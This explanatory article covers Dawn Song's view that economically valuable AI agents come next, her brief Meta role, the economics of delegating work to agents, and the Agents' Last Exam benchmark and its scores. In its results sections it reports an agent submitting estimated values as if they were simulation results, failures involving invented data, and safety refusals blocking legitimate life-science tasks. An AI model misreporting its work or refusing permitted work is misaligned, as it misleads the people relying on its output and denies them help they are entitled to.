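# Dawn Song's claim that economically valuable agents are the next frontier of AI

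## What Dawn Song said, and her role at Meta

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, who has spent most of her career on computer security. In late June 2026, a few days before she joined Meta as a vice-president of AI research, she talked to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. In one sentence, its reporters summarized her view that the next frontier for AI is agents that can do "economically valuable" work in many real-world fields. An agent here is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or desktop software.

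Other outlets repeated the claim and attributed it to Meta, but Song did not yet work there when she made it. In October 2026, Meta said it was letting go of the people it had hired from her start-up.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions; OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. An agent is a model and a harness working together on a task.

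Suppose a dental clinic emails a patient because it has to move an appointment, and the patient asks an agent to reschedule it. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of available tools: the mailbox, the calendar and a browser. The model produces only text, which the harness turns into clicks and messages. The model's first output is a request to open the clinic's email, and the harness opens it and sends back the text. The next two outputs are requests for the calendar, which shows that Thursday afternoon is free, and for the clinic's booking page. After perhaps ten such rounds, the agent has booked a slot, put the new time in the calendar and sent the clinic a short reply.

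If a chatbot misreads the date in that email, the patient gets a wrong answer and may notice, but if an agent misreads it, the patient has an appointment on the wrong day. 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* ("Why Virtue AI?"), a July 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, describes this difference as a shift in risk from saying something wrong to doing something wrong. Its examples of what a company's agent may be able to reach include databases, code and internal systems.

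A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For the appointment agent, someone could prepare two hundred requests, check the calendar after each one and report the share handled correctly. That score would measure the model and the harness together, so the same model might do better or worse in a different harness. It would also cover only the tasks that someone had thought to include and knew how to check. This second limit matters for a claim about "economically valuable" work, because whoever picks the tasks also decides what counts as valuable.

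### The interview in Dalian

Song spoke to the newspaper on the sidelines of the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026), which Chow wrote with Xinmei Shen, appeared the following Monday, 29 June. Song had not yet taken up her post at Meta when she gave the interview, but she had announced the move on X by the time the article appeared, so the reporters could use her new title.

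The article quotes two sentences from Song about agents. In one, she says the goal "is not to replace humans". In the other, she says she wants agents to become more effective in important real-world domains and to "help humans do this work better and provide more economic value". The phrase "next frontier" is the reporters' own. In the sentence that states the claim, they put only "economically valuable" in quotation marks.

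Song's quoted words express an aim, which the reporters' summary turns into something closer to a forecast. She doesn't give a date, a level of performance that agents would have to reach, or a way to tell valuable work from other work in either quotation. Her group had, however, just published an attempt at that last distinction in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that her Berkeley centre had introduced earlier that month. Chow describes its tasks as "economically valuable", again in quotation marks. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on her move, says the benchmark is meant to find out whether agents can really complete economically valuable work across a wide range of real-world fields, which is nearly the wording of the "next frontier" sentence. It seems likely that the interview was largely about the benchmark and that the claim took its wording from there. Song had therefore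 just helped to build a test for the frontier she named, though that doesn't make her claim wrong.

Song also believed that agents come next before she took the job at Meta. In September 2024 she launched an open online course on agents, which she had developed with a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The course description was reproduced by ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Song is one of the lead investigators. It calls agents built on language models "the upcoming breakthrough in AI" and predicts that they will change daily life through automation and personalization. That passage does not mention paid work. By 2026 paid work had become central to what she was saying, as had the assurance about not replacing people.

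The headlines went further than the quotations. The South China Morning Post called Song Meta's "AI research chief", and two technology sites did the same within hours. In TechRadar, *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) has "research chief" in the headline but "AI Research VP" in the summary. In eWeek, *Meta's New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value* (Jungco, 2026) has the same mismatch, and the "must" in its headline is stronger than anything in the two quoted sentences. Hale also attributes to Song the view that many benchmarks are irrelevant at a time when companies struggle to show a return on their AI spending. This is a paraphrase too, and it calls for some care because Song's own group makes benchmarks.

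### From software flaws to AI agents

Song earned her first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a master's at Carnegie Mellon University in 1999 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 2002. She taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2007 and then moved to Berkeley. In 2010 she won a MacArthur Fellowship, a large American award that winners can spend as they choose.

The MacArthur Foundation's *About Dawn's Work* (2010) contrasts Song's research with much of computer security, which consists of finding and fixing programming errors one at a time. Song looked for patterns that hold across a whole class of weaknesses, so that one defence could cover all of them. She also studied patches, which repair a flaw but reveal it to attackers. She showed that an algorithm can use a patch as a template to generate new programs that exploit the same flaw, and that these sometimes get around the repair as well.

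机器之心 singles out Song's 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis. This technique labels any data that arrives from an untrusted source, follows the label while the program runs, and raises an alarm if the labelled data begins to control what the program does. Agents have a closely related problem because they read web pages and emails that strangers wrote, and then act. Song's turn from ordinary software to agents is therefore a smaller step than her list of research fields might suggest.

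At Berkeley she co-directs the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, the centre behind Agents' Last Exam. She also has a fellowship from a philanthropic programme for a project on AI-written code. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, she wants AI tools to produce, along with the code, a formal definition of "secure" for that code and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. This is meant to rule out entire classes of flaws before anyone uses the software.

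Virtue AI, the start-up she founded with Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, sells security for companies that use AI. One product does automated red teaming, attacking a customer's system before launch to find out where it breaks. Another monitors the system after launch and blocks dangerous steps, such as an agent's attempt to use a tool that company policy forbids. Virtue AI also sells governance tools that help companies show auditors what their AI did and under which rules. According to 雷峰网, banks and insurers were among the first to treat such protection as a necessity, because regulators watch them closely and they hold a lot of sensitive data.

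### A vice-president, hired for safety and security

The division that Song joined, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), builds Meta's AI models and products. Fortune (2025) reported its creation in June of that year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, combined the company's AI businesses and projects into one organisation and appointed Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang was still running the division three weeks before Song arrived, as The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026) shows.

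Song was to report to Nat Friedman, an MSL executive, rather than directly to Wang, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (25 June 2026), which draws on an internal memo. Li would also report to Friedman, and Koyejo would report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Wang was the head of MSL, although 机器之心 gives Friedman that title. Friedman oversaw the AI product side, at least in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025).

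"Research chief" is therefore a poor description of Song's job. She had at least two layers of management above her in Meta's AI organisation, and someone else ran the fundamental research laboratory. If Friedman's responsibilities had not changed since the autumn, Song's position in the organisation was also closer to the people who ship products than to those who do long-range research.

Her task was also narrower than the title suggests. In her post on X, Song wrote that she and "many members of the Virtue AI team" were joining to help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security. Meta's reason, according to the memo, is that it ships AI products to billions of people and is building more capable agents, so "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational". Neither text puts her in charge of deciding which agents Meta should build or what work they should do, although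 her remark in Dalian was about what agents are for.

雷峰网, whose article follows Li most closely, reports that Meta had used Virtue AI's tools as a customer for some time before the two sides discussed hiring. Li and the team considered joining because Meta planned to build personalized agents that would know a user's preferences and act on the user's behalf. Other companies had also shown interest. The team weighed how much research freedom it would keep, whether it could stay together and what it owed its existing customers. It also worried about being sidelined at Meta, with no influence on the core systems.

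The Chinese article treats the deal as an acquisition, but says it was closer in form to hiring a team. Axios describes it as the latest case of a large company hiring a group of people from a start-up without buying the start-up. Neither side disclosed the terms.

### The end of the arrangement

It lasted a little over three months. On 2 October 2026, Gold (2026) reported in the Semafor news article *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed this to clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn’t work out as planned". He added that MSL was still focused on safety, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and the risks of the most advanced models.

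This account is vague and gives only one side. "Work styles" might refer to a quarrel over publishing research, a quarrel over how quickly to release products, or friction between academics and managers. Gold reads the departures as a sign that Meta has not settled its approach to AI safety, which is plausible but goes beyond anything Stone said. Nothing in the public record suggests that the two sides disagreed over the idea that agents should do economically valuable work. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer two weeks later, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

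It is not certain that Song herself has left Meta. Stone's statement most naturally includes her, since she co-founded Virtue AI and joined Meta with its group. But the statement refers to a group of employees, and Meta could have made a separate arrangement with her as a vice-president. 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, a Korean report on the Semafor story, names Song, Li and Koyejo among the people Meta hired in June, then reports that the Virtue AI hires were dismissed as a group, without stating that Song was one of them. No available source confirms by name that she left, quotes her about it or says what she does now. She was a Berkeley professor throughout the reporting on her move, and there is no sign that she has given up that post.

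The uncertainty matters little for the claim about agents, because Song made it as a Berkeley researcher explaining a new benchmark, and Meta has never adopted her words as its policy.

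## What "economically valuable" means

### From OpenAI's Charter to Song's agents

The best-known source of the phrase is OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web took this to mean machines smarter than people in its news report *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (10 April 2018), but the definition is about output. One can apply it by comparing what people and machines produce, without settling what thinking is.

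The comparison is still hard to make because "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the answers can differ. A system that handled all of a country's clerical work and none of its management would do a larger share of the work measured by hours than by wages. The wording has also varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, used "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" when OpenAI announced a new legal structure for raising capital. The principles that OpenAI issued in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

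Song used "economically valuable" in a more modest sense. The aim she described to Chow was to build agents that help people work better, which doesn't require agents to do most work or outperform anyone. Suppose an agent prepares customs forms reliably enough to be worth using, but is worse than an experienced broker and useless at everything else. It would be progress towards her goal, but would contribute almost nothing towards meeting the Charter's definition.

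Her usage is closer to that of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper that applies the phrase to individual tasks. A task can be economically valuable whether or not AGI exists, but this usage requires someone to decide which tasks qualify and how much they are worth.

### Wages, prices, finished projects and savings

Loosely, economically valuable work is work that someone would pay to have done. Researchers measure this value in several ways, most commonly starting from wages. GDPval, a benchmark of office work, covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying the hours an expert needs for it by the median hourly wage in that occupation.

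Valuing a task by the wages paid for the time it takes makes an accountant's task comparable with a nurse's, because official wage data cover hundreds of occupations. But a wage is what an employer pays for the work, which may be far from what the work is worth to the employer. A task also looks more valuable if people do it slowly, and a badly paid occupation looks unimportant however much others depend on it.

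A price a client paid is better evidence, because the client decided the result was worth at least that much. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) values freelance projects at what the human version cost. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark does the same for more than 1,400 programming jobs with over $1 million in total payouts, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

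Adding up prices gives a few large jobs most of the weight. In the Remote Labor Index the mean price is about $633 and the median is $200, so an agent that completed the cheaper half of the projects would earn at most about a sixth of the total. Prices also exist only for work that people buy by the piece. An employee's monthly reconciliation of the accounts is valuable, but nobody prices it separately.

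Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), including Song, takes a third approach and uses projects that professionals had already completed. It groups occupations from the US government's classification by the kind of software work they involve, rather than choosing industries by economic rank. A finished project shows that the work arose in somebody's job and took an expert real time, so the exam can include fields too small for a ranking by GDP. But even a report that nobody read counts as a finished project, so completion doesn't show how much the work was worth.

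Wages, prices and finished projects all reflect the work as people do it now. Someone deciding whether to hand a task to an agent needs to know how much they would save after paying for the agent, checking its work and fixing its failures. This saving depends on the agent and the person as well as the task, so it cannot serve as a fixed label on the task. It also excludes effects on anyone other than the person delegating.

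In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks mainly by economic value, because they think it treats the agent as a replacement for the worker. They start from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Reporters, for instance, most wanted help checking facts against reference material, whereas in one GDPval task the sources are already assembled and the agent edits the story. The two approaches are closer than the objection suggests, since Li and colleagues still rank occupations by total wages once workers' willingness to delegate passes a minimum. Starting from workers' preferences does fit Song's remark about helping people do their work better.

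### When delegation pays

Suppose a person could do a task at a cost of W. An agent costs c to run and succeeds with probability p. Somebody checks every result at a cost of v. For now, assume that the check catches every failure and that the person then does the task from scratch. The expected cost of delegating is c + v + (1 − p)W, and subtracting this from W gives:

saving = pW − c − v

Delegation therefore pays when p is above (c + v)/W. If W is $400, c is $10 and v is $80, the threshold is 22.5%, so an agent that fails three times out of four is still worth using. If checking costs $200, the threshold rises to 52.5%. The running cost hardly matters here, because cutting it to zero would lower the threshold only from 22.5% to 20%.

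| Chance of success | Saving if checking costs $80 | Saving if checking costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$10 | −$130 |
| 50% | $110 | −$10 |
| 80% | $230 | $110 |
| 100% | $310 | $190 |

Patwardhan and colleagues make the same calculation for GDPval. The average task cost $361 when an expert did it, and reviewing a model's version cost $86, which puts the threshold at about 24%. GPT-4o produced the better version 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised costs by about 11%. GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut them by about 15%. Both models are long out of date, but the method still applies.

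The calculation is somewhat unfair to the agent. Beating an expert's version is a stricter test than being good enough to use, and when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing versions, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". The calculation also assumes that the expert never fails and that nobody needs to check the expert's work.

Leaving out the cost of checking has a much larger effect in the other direction. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2 on the 220 public GDPval tasks. Whenever another model judged its output at least as good as the expert's, they credited it with the expert's hours at the median wage. They subtracted the running cost but nothing for review or liability, which left a net value of $72 per task. That is less than the $86 that review cost on the same set of tasks. The comparison is rough, because they weight occupations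 by economic size and because a grader new to a task probably needs longer than the person who commissioned it. Still, checking could plausibly use up the whole gain.

The choice of W matters about as much. When Zeinali and colleagues compared the model with experts who were already using AI, its net value fell by 70%, to roughly $22 per task. Those experts worked faster, and the model matched their output only about half as often. The right W is the cost of the best alternative available today, which for many professionals is doing the task themselves with a chatbot.

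Checks also miss things. Let q be the probability, over all tasks, that a failure gets through unnoticed, and L the loss it causes. In those cases the person avoids the cost of redoing the task but suffers the loss, so the saving changes by q(W − L):

saving = pW − c − v + q(W − L)

With an 80% chance of success and checking at $80, the saving was $230. If 5% of tasks end in an unnoticed failure that costs $5,000, the saving drops to zero. At $50,000 per failure, delegation loses $2,250 per task on average. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such losses out of their calculation but acknowledge that failures can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

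If L is smaller than W, the added term is positive, because a failure is not worth catching when redoing the task costs more than the damage. Better agents also make it rational to stop checking. Skipping the check saves v and the cost of redoing failed tasks, but lets every failure do its damage. Skipping is cheaper than a perfect check when L is below W + v/(1 − p). In the example with $80 checks, that limit is $800 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and $2,000 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

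*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds a related effect in a more general model, where a worker chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker and the employer bear different losses from a mistake, so the worker can gain from delegating while the employer loses. A small difference in how well workers spot errors can switch their best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without a check. A better AI system can leave the employer worse off, because workers have less reason to check its output. The result is theoretical, but it doesn't depend on workers being lazy or misjudging the AI.

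### Hard cases

A company that sells fake product reviews pays people to write them. This work has a wage, a price and finished projects, and an agent could probably do it at a large net saving. It is economically valuable by all these measures because none of them counts the harm to shoppers misled by the reviews. OpenAI addresses harm separately from its definition of AGI, in a pledge to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity.

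Honest work raises the same problem when outsiders bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will profit from deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, since the firms keep the gains and others carry much of the risk. One could count everybody's losses in L, but that requires a decision about whose interests matter, which can't be settled with wage or price data.

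Unpaid care has the opposite problem, because a benchmark built on wages, clients or professional portfolios leaves it out. A woman who sorts out her father's prescriptions and insurance claims every week has none of these. The net saving can include her work if W is what she would pay to have the time back. It is less clear how to treat the parts of care she would not hand over to an agent at any success rate, such as sitting with him at the clinic. Asking people what they want to delegate, as Li and colleagues do, seems better here, although their survey covers only paid occupations.

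The price of work can also fall because agents do it well. If an agent can produce a $400 translation for $10, clients will soon stop paying $400. Each translation the agent does is then worth very little at the new price, even though it would have been worth $400 at the old one, because most of the gain has gone to the clients.

Mazeika and colleagues measure this with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when each one goes to the cheapest producer able to complete it. Suppose ten projects cost $400 each and an agent can do four of them for $10 each. The total falls by 39%, from $4,000 to $2,440. Autoflation has no separate term for the cost of checking, which would keep the price above $10. A seller who guarantees the work has to recover both the cost of the attempt (c) and the cost of checking it (v) every time. With $80 checks and a 90% success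 rate, that is about $100 per finished translation. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect pay for easily measured work across the economy to fall towards the cost of computing, and income to move to those who can verify results and accept liability for them.

Falling prices also complicate the Charter's definition. If work is valued at current prices, the tasks machines do cheaply become a smaller share of all valuable work, so meeting the definition depends more on the tasks they still cannot do. Using prices from a fixed date would solve this, but the Charter gives no date.

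Finally, some deliverables take as much work to check as to make. To verify a summary of two hundred court rulings, a lawyer may have to read all of them. If v equals W, the saving is negative even if the agent never fails, because the lawyer has paid for the agent and still done all the reading. Delegation then saves money only if she checks a sample and accepts some risk, or if the agent makes checking easier, for instance by linking each statement to the passage that supports it.

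Catalini and colleagues argue that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could judge the results in seconds. They add that an investment decision may take years to prove wrong, and whoever approved it carries the risk until then.

Benchmark scores do not reflect this cost. Agents' Last Exam can compare an agent's output with a reference because an expert has already done the project, but a customer who commissions new work usually has no reference. A pass rate estimates p but gives almost no information about v.

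### Where benchmarks and economic value diverge

Existing tests cover some kinds of work far more than others, whatever their designers mean by value. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. It came out in March 2026, so it does not include Agents' Last Exam.

Wang and colleagues built two classifications from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides work by activity, such as getting information or dealing with people, with 41 kinds at its most detailed level. A language model assigned a sample of 10,288 benchmark tasks to categories in both, and a manual check of 90 assignments found about 90% agreement. For each category,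 they compared the number of benchmark tasks with the number of workers and their total pay, calculated as employment times median salary.

Benchmark tasks cluster in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is an estimated 88% digital and among the most valuable by total pay, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%, while legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. Low-paid personal care and service work also gets little attention, so the distribution of tasks matches neither pay nor the number of workers.

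The tasks are similarly concentrated by activity. They focus on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job-family classification and 85.4% of the activity classification. GDPval covers the most of any single benchmark, at 47.8% and 58.5%.

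Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to convenience, since researchers favour tasks they can state clearly and check automatically. That is plausible, but the skew may be less of a mistake than it looks. Work that is easy to check in a benchmark is often cheap to check in a company too, and for a given W and p, the net saving is larger when v is smaller. Programming also contributes to many other kinds of work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

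Total pay is a weak guide to what agents could contribute. Much of a manager's salary pays for taking responsibility and dealing with people, and the share of tasks that are digital doesn't show how much of that an agent could take over. Counting tasks is also a crude measure of effort, because a benchmark with three hundred simple tasks counts for more than one with fifty hard ones. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a figure as low as 0.3% for legal work, which is well paid and done largely on computers.

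## How Agents' Last Exam works and what agents score

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests work that most benchmarks leave out. Each task is based on a project that a professional completed on a computer, and the tasks range from simulating a plastics mould to calculating legal fees. Sun and colleagues think a shortage of good tests is the main reason gains on benchmarks have not brought more economic gains, and they see ALE as a remedy. In their June 2026 results, the best agent received full credit on about a quarter of the public tasks. By late November, the best agent passed 46% of a revised set.

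### From occupations to subfields

The group started from O\*NET, the occupational database that Wang and colleagues also used. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen its 1,016 entries for work that people do at a computer, that needs expertise and that produces something others can check objectively. After merging variants of the same occupation, they had 117 left, compared with 867 in the official US list, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC).

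The researchers then regrouped this work by field, method and product, so work from one occupation can fall under several subfields. This gave 51 subfields, and they added four for digital work too new to be in the 2018 SOC. The 55 subfields form 13 clusters, such as engineering, life sciences, and business and finance.

Sun and colleagues find that ALE covers all 55 subfields on this map, while GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. The comparison favours ALE because the map was drawn for it. The map also leaves out work whose results nobody can check objectively, which includes much of what managers do. ALE therefore probably does little to fill the gap in management work that Wang and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks.

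### How a project becomes a task

Yiyou Sun, the paper's lead author, explained what a task needs to be admitted in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026). Snorkel AI is a data company that helped fund and build the benchmark. A task must be representative of current practice, complex and verifiable, meaning that a program can score the result. Structural engineers, for instance, now use Rhino or SolidWorks to turn flat drawings into three-dimensional models, so a task that required AutoCAD would test an outdated method. A job that takes one or two clicks is too simple.

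A request to design an original role-playing game fails the last condition, because grading it would be a matter of opinion. The group instead asks for a copy of a particular existing game in a new engine, so that a program can compare the two games frame by frame. Making a task verifiable can make it less representative of real work. In this case, copying a game is easier to grade than designing one, but it is further from what a studio pays a designer to do.

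A task goes through five stages. First, an advisory committee of practitioners and academics helps recruit specialists. A specialist then submits a past project, usually one that took days or weeks, with its input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a way to evaluate it. Reviewers accept the proposal or return it for revision, much as an academic conference would. Next, engineers install the software, write the grading code and do a trial run, and they go back to the specialist if something is missing. Finally, an expert committee checks that the reference answer is correct, that the materials contain enough information to reach it, and that the tolerances are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous.

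Agents' Last Exam has 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances, according to the October 2026 version of the paper. A workflow is a type of job with one grader, and an instance is that job with a particular set of inputs. One milling workflow, for example, has 18 instances, each with a different workpiece. About a tenth of the instances are public. The group keeps the rest private and plans to swap tasks between the two pools roughly every six months, so that developers cannot tune their agents to a fixed set.

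According to *Agents Last Exam*, the data page of Song's Berkeley centre, Berkeley RDI, anyone can access the task descriptions and input files for the public tasks, but only approved people can get the reference answers. They must agree not to train models on the answers.

### One task from start to score

Manufacturers make many plastic parts by forcing melted plastic into a mould. A mould is expensive to change, so engineers first simulate how the plastic will fill it, cool and warp. In one ALE task, the agent receives a project for Moldex3D, a program for such simulations, along with a file of process settings and an empty results template. It has to enter the settings, run the simulation, and report pressures, forces, times, volume and weight.

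Before the agent starts, the test software sets up a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Google's cloud, copies in the project and launches the programs the task needs. The agent reads from an input folder and may write only to an output folder. Only the grader uses the reference folder, which holds the correct values and is outside the agent's workspace.

The agent then works in the usual loop. The harness carries out each action the model chooses and sends back the result, such as a screenshot or the output of a command. The agent can take 14 desktop actions, including clicking, dragging and typing, and it can also use the command line, edit files and search the web. When the record of the session gets too long for the model, the harness summarizes the older parts.

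The loop runs until the model ends it. If that takes more than five hours, the harness stops the agent and the grader scores whatever is in the output folder. The time limit stopped 3.8% of the runs that Sun and colleagues report, and 6.4% of those on the hardest tasks. Runs on the hardest tasks that ended in time scored only 7% on average, so the limit explains little of the failure on those tasks.

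The mould grader gives a score of zero if the results file is missing, malformed or empty. Otherwise, it compares each number with the hidden reference and allows an error of 1%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 out of 1 in the run that the paper describes. It set up the simulation correctly, but some of the values it submitted were its own estimates rather than results from a completed simulation. A toolmaker who received that file might not be able to tell which numbers to trust, so the score overstates how useful the file is.

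Sun and colleagues call this two-step marking "gate-and-score", and most tasks use it. The milling workflow has a stricter gate. An agent plans the path of a cutting tool, and the grader first checks whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If it would, the score is zero. If not, the grader simulates the cutting and compares 10,000 points on the finished surface with the reference part:

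score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

The agent scores 0.845 if 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2.0 mm. If it produces the same surface but with one collision, it scores zero, which is reasonable because a machine shop could not run that program.

The full pass rate counts only tasks that earn full credit, so a score of 0.845 counts toward the mean score but not the pass rate. Under the formula, a milling task earns full credit only if every sampled point lies within 0.3 mm, but a less exact part might still be good enough for some customers. The pass rate can therefore exclude useful work, and the mean score includes partial credit for some work that nobody could use.

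### Results in June 2026

Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that the agents of the time could partly complete. Full-Spectrum has 55 and covers every subfield at least once. Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The tiers add up to 160 tasks, but only 152 are distinct because some belong to more than one tier.

The table gives the pass rate and then the mean score, both in percent, for five of the strongest configurations. ALE-Claw is the group's own harness, a pared-down version of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The cost is what the model providers charge for one pass through all three tiers.

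| Harness and model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall pass rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 24.0 | $570 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 | 23.0 | $326 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 22.0 | $2,402 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 32.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 | 20.7 | $180 |
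| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 34.3 / 61.1 | 18.2 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 8.8 | 20.4 | $87 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall pass rate but passed none of the hardest tasks. ALE-Claw, using the same model, had higher mean scores than Codex in every tier. The one-point gap between their overall pass rates amounts to only one or two tasks, so neither is clearly better.

In the paper's main comparison, four of the 16 pairings of a harness and a model each passed one of the 38 tasks in Last-Exam, a pass rate of 2.6%. The other twelve passed none, so the average was about 0.7%. Reports that put the pass rate below 1% are also correct, because they refer to an average.

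The best agent's overall score has also varied. Berkeley RDI's newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) put it at 25.2% in a July comparison with other benchmarks, while the October version of the paper has 24.0%, a difference of about two tasks. The newsletter may have used earlier results. The paper first appeared on 5 June, but the later version includes models whose announcements were consulted on 11 June, according to its reference list, so the researchers revised the table after the paper first appeared.

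The zeros on Last-Exam are weaker evidence about the limits of AI than they seem. Sun and colleagues describe the tier as the hardest workflows and say most agents pass none of them. If they chose the tasks partly because agents failed them, low scores are expected. Full-Spectrum is a better measure of how agents perform across professions because it has to include every subfield. The best pass rate on it was 23.6%.

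Agents also do much worse on ALE than on Terminal-Bench, a better-known test of command-line work. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 82% of Terminal-Bench tasks but passed only 23.3% of the 105 ALE tasks that an agent can attempt on Linux without a graphical desktop. The need to operate desktop programs therefore can't be the main reason for its low score.

### The cost of a pass

Dividing total cost by the number of passes gives a rough cost per pass. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed about 38 tasks across the three tiers for $570, or about $15 each. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed between 34 and 35 for $2,402, or about $70 each. The cheapest of the five, Cursor with Composer 2.5, passed about 33 for $87, or less than $3 each. Tasks that belong to two tiers count twice in both the costs and the passes.

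These prices exclude virtual machines, software licences and the work of checking which attempts succeeded. Checking could easily be the largest of these costs. If checking each result took $80 of a person's time, checking alone would cost more than $330 per success at a pass rate of 24%.

An agent with a low pass rate can still save money on a long job. Suppose an expert would charge $2,000 for a project, and the agent's version costs $4 to produce and $400 to check. Using the agent then saves money on average if it succeeds more than about 20% of the time and the check catches every failure. By that calculation, some of the June agents were good enough for a few jobs of this kind, though ALE's scores cannot show which ones.

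Agents that used the same model differed greatly in speed. With GPT-5.5, Codex took 390 hours to go through the three tiers, or nearly two and a half hours per task, while ALE-Claw took 52 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. Their pass rates were almost the same.

### Strong fields and weak ones

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored high and low in much the same fields. Their mean scores were highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55% to 85%. Business and legal tasks came next, at 50% to 55%, and education was last, below 25%. Sun and colleagues suspect that developers train their models far more on tasks close to programming than on specialized professional work. That may explain the high scores in mathematics, but the reason for those in agriculture is less obvious.

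Some of the differences between models come from safety refusals rather than skill. Yiyou Sun said in his talk that such refusals were part of the reason certain Claude models did poorly in the life sciences, and that the group had to run the refused tasks several times. A customer with legitimate laboratory work would run into the same refusals, which better training in biology would not fix.

Agents also avoid graphical software. Although 34% of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, clicks and other desktop actions make up a small share of what most agents do. They tend to write a script or work on the files directly, which is enough to pass some brain-imaging tasks without opening the 3D viewer. Yiyou Sun doesn't mind, because only the output matters to him. He estimates that agents are about 50 times slower with a graphical interface than with the command line. But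 avoiding the interface doesn't work when a program has no usable command line, as is often the case with the proprietary software that companies rely on.

### Why agents fail

To find out why agents fail, the researchers used language models to sort the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7, excluding those that hit the time limit. Codex read the logs of each run and wrote a structured analysis, which GPT-4o then assigned to a category.

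| Main cause | Share of failures | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approach | 47% | Wrong strategy 30%, stopped too early 17% |
| Lack of understanding | 31% | Missing domain knowledge 25%, invented data or results 6% |
| Faulty execution | 22% | Wrong output format 10%, bugs 8%, trouble with graphical software 4% |

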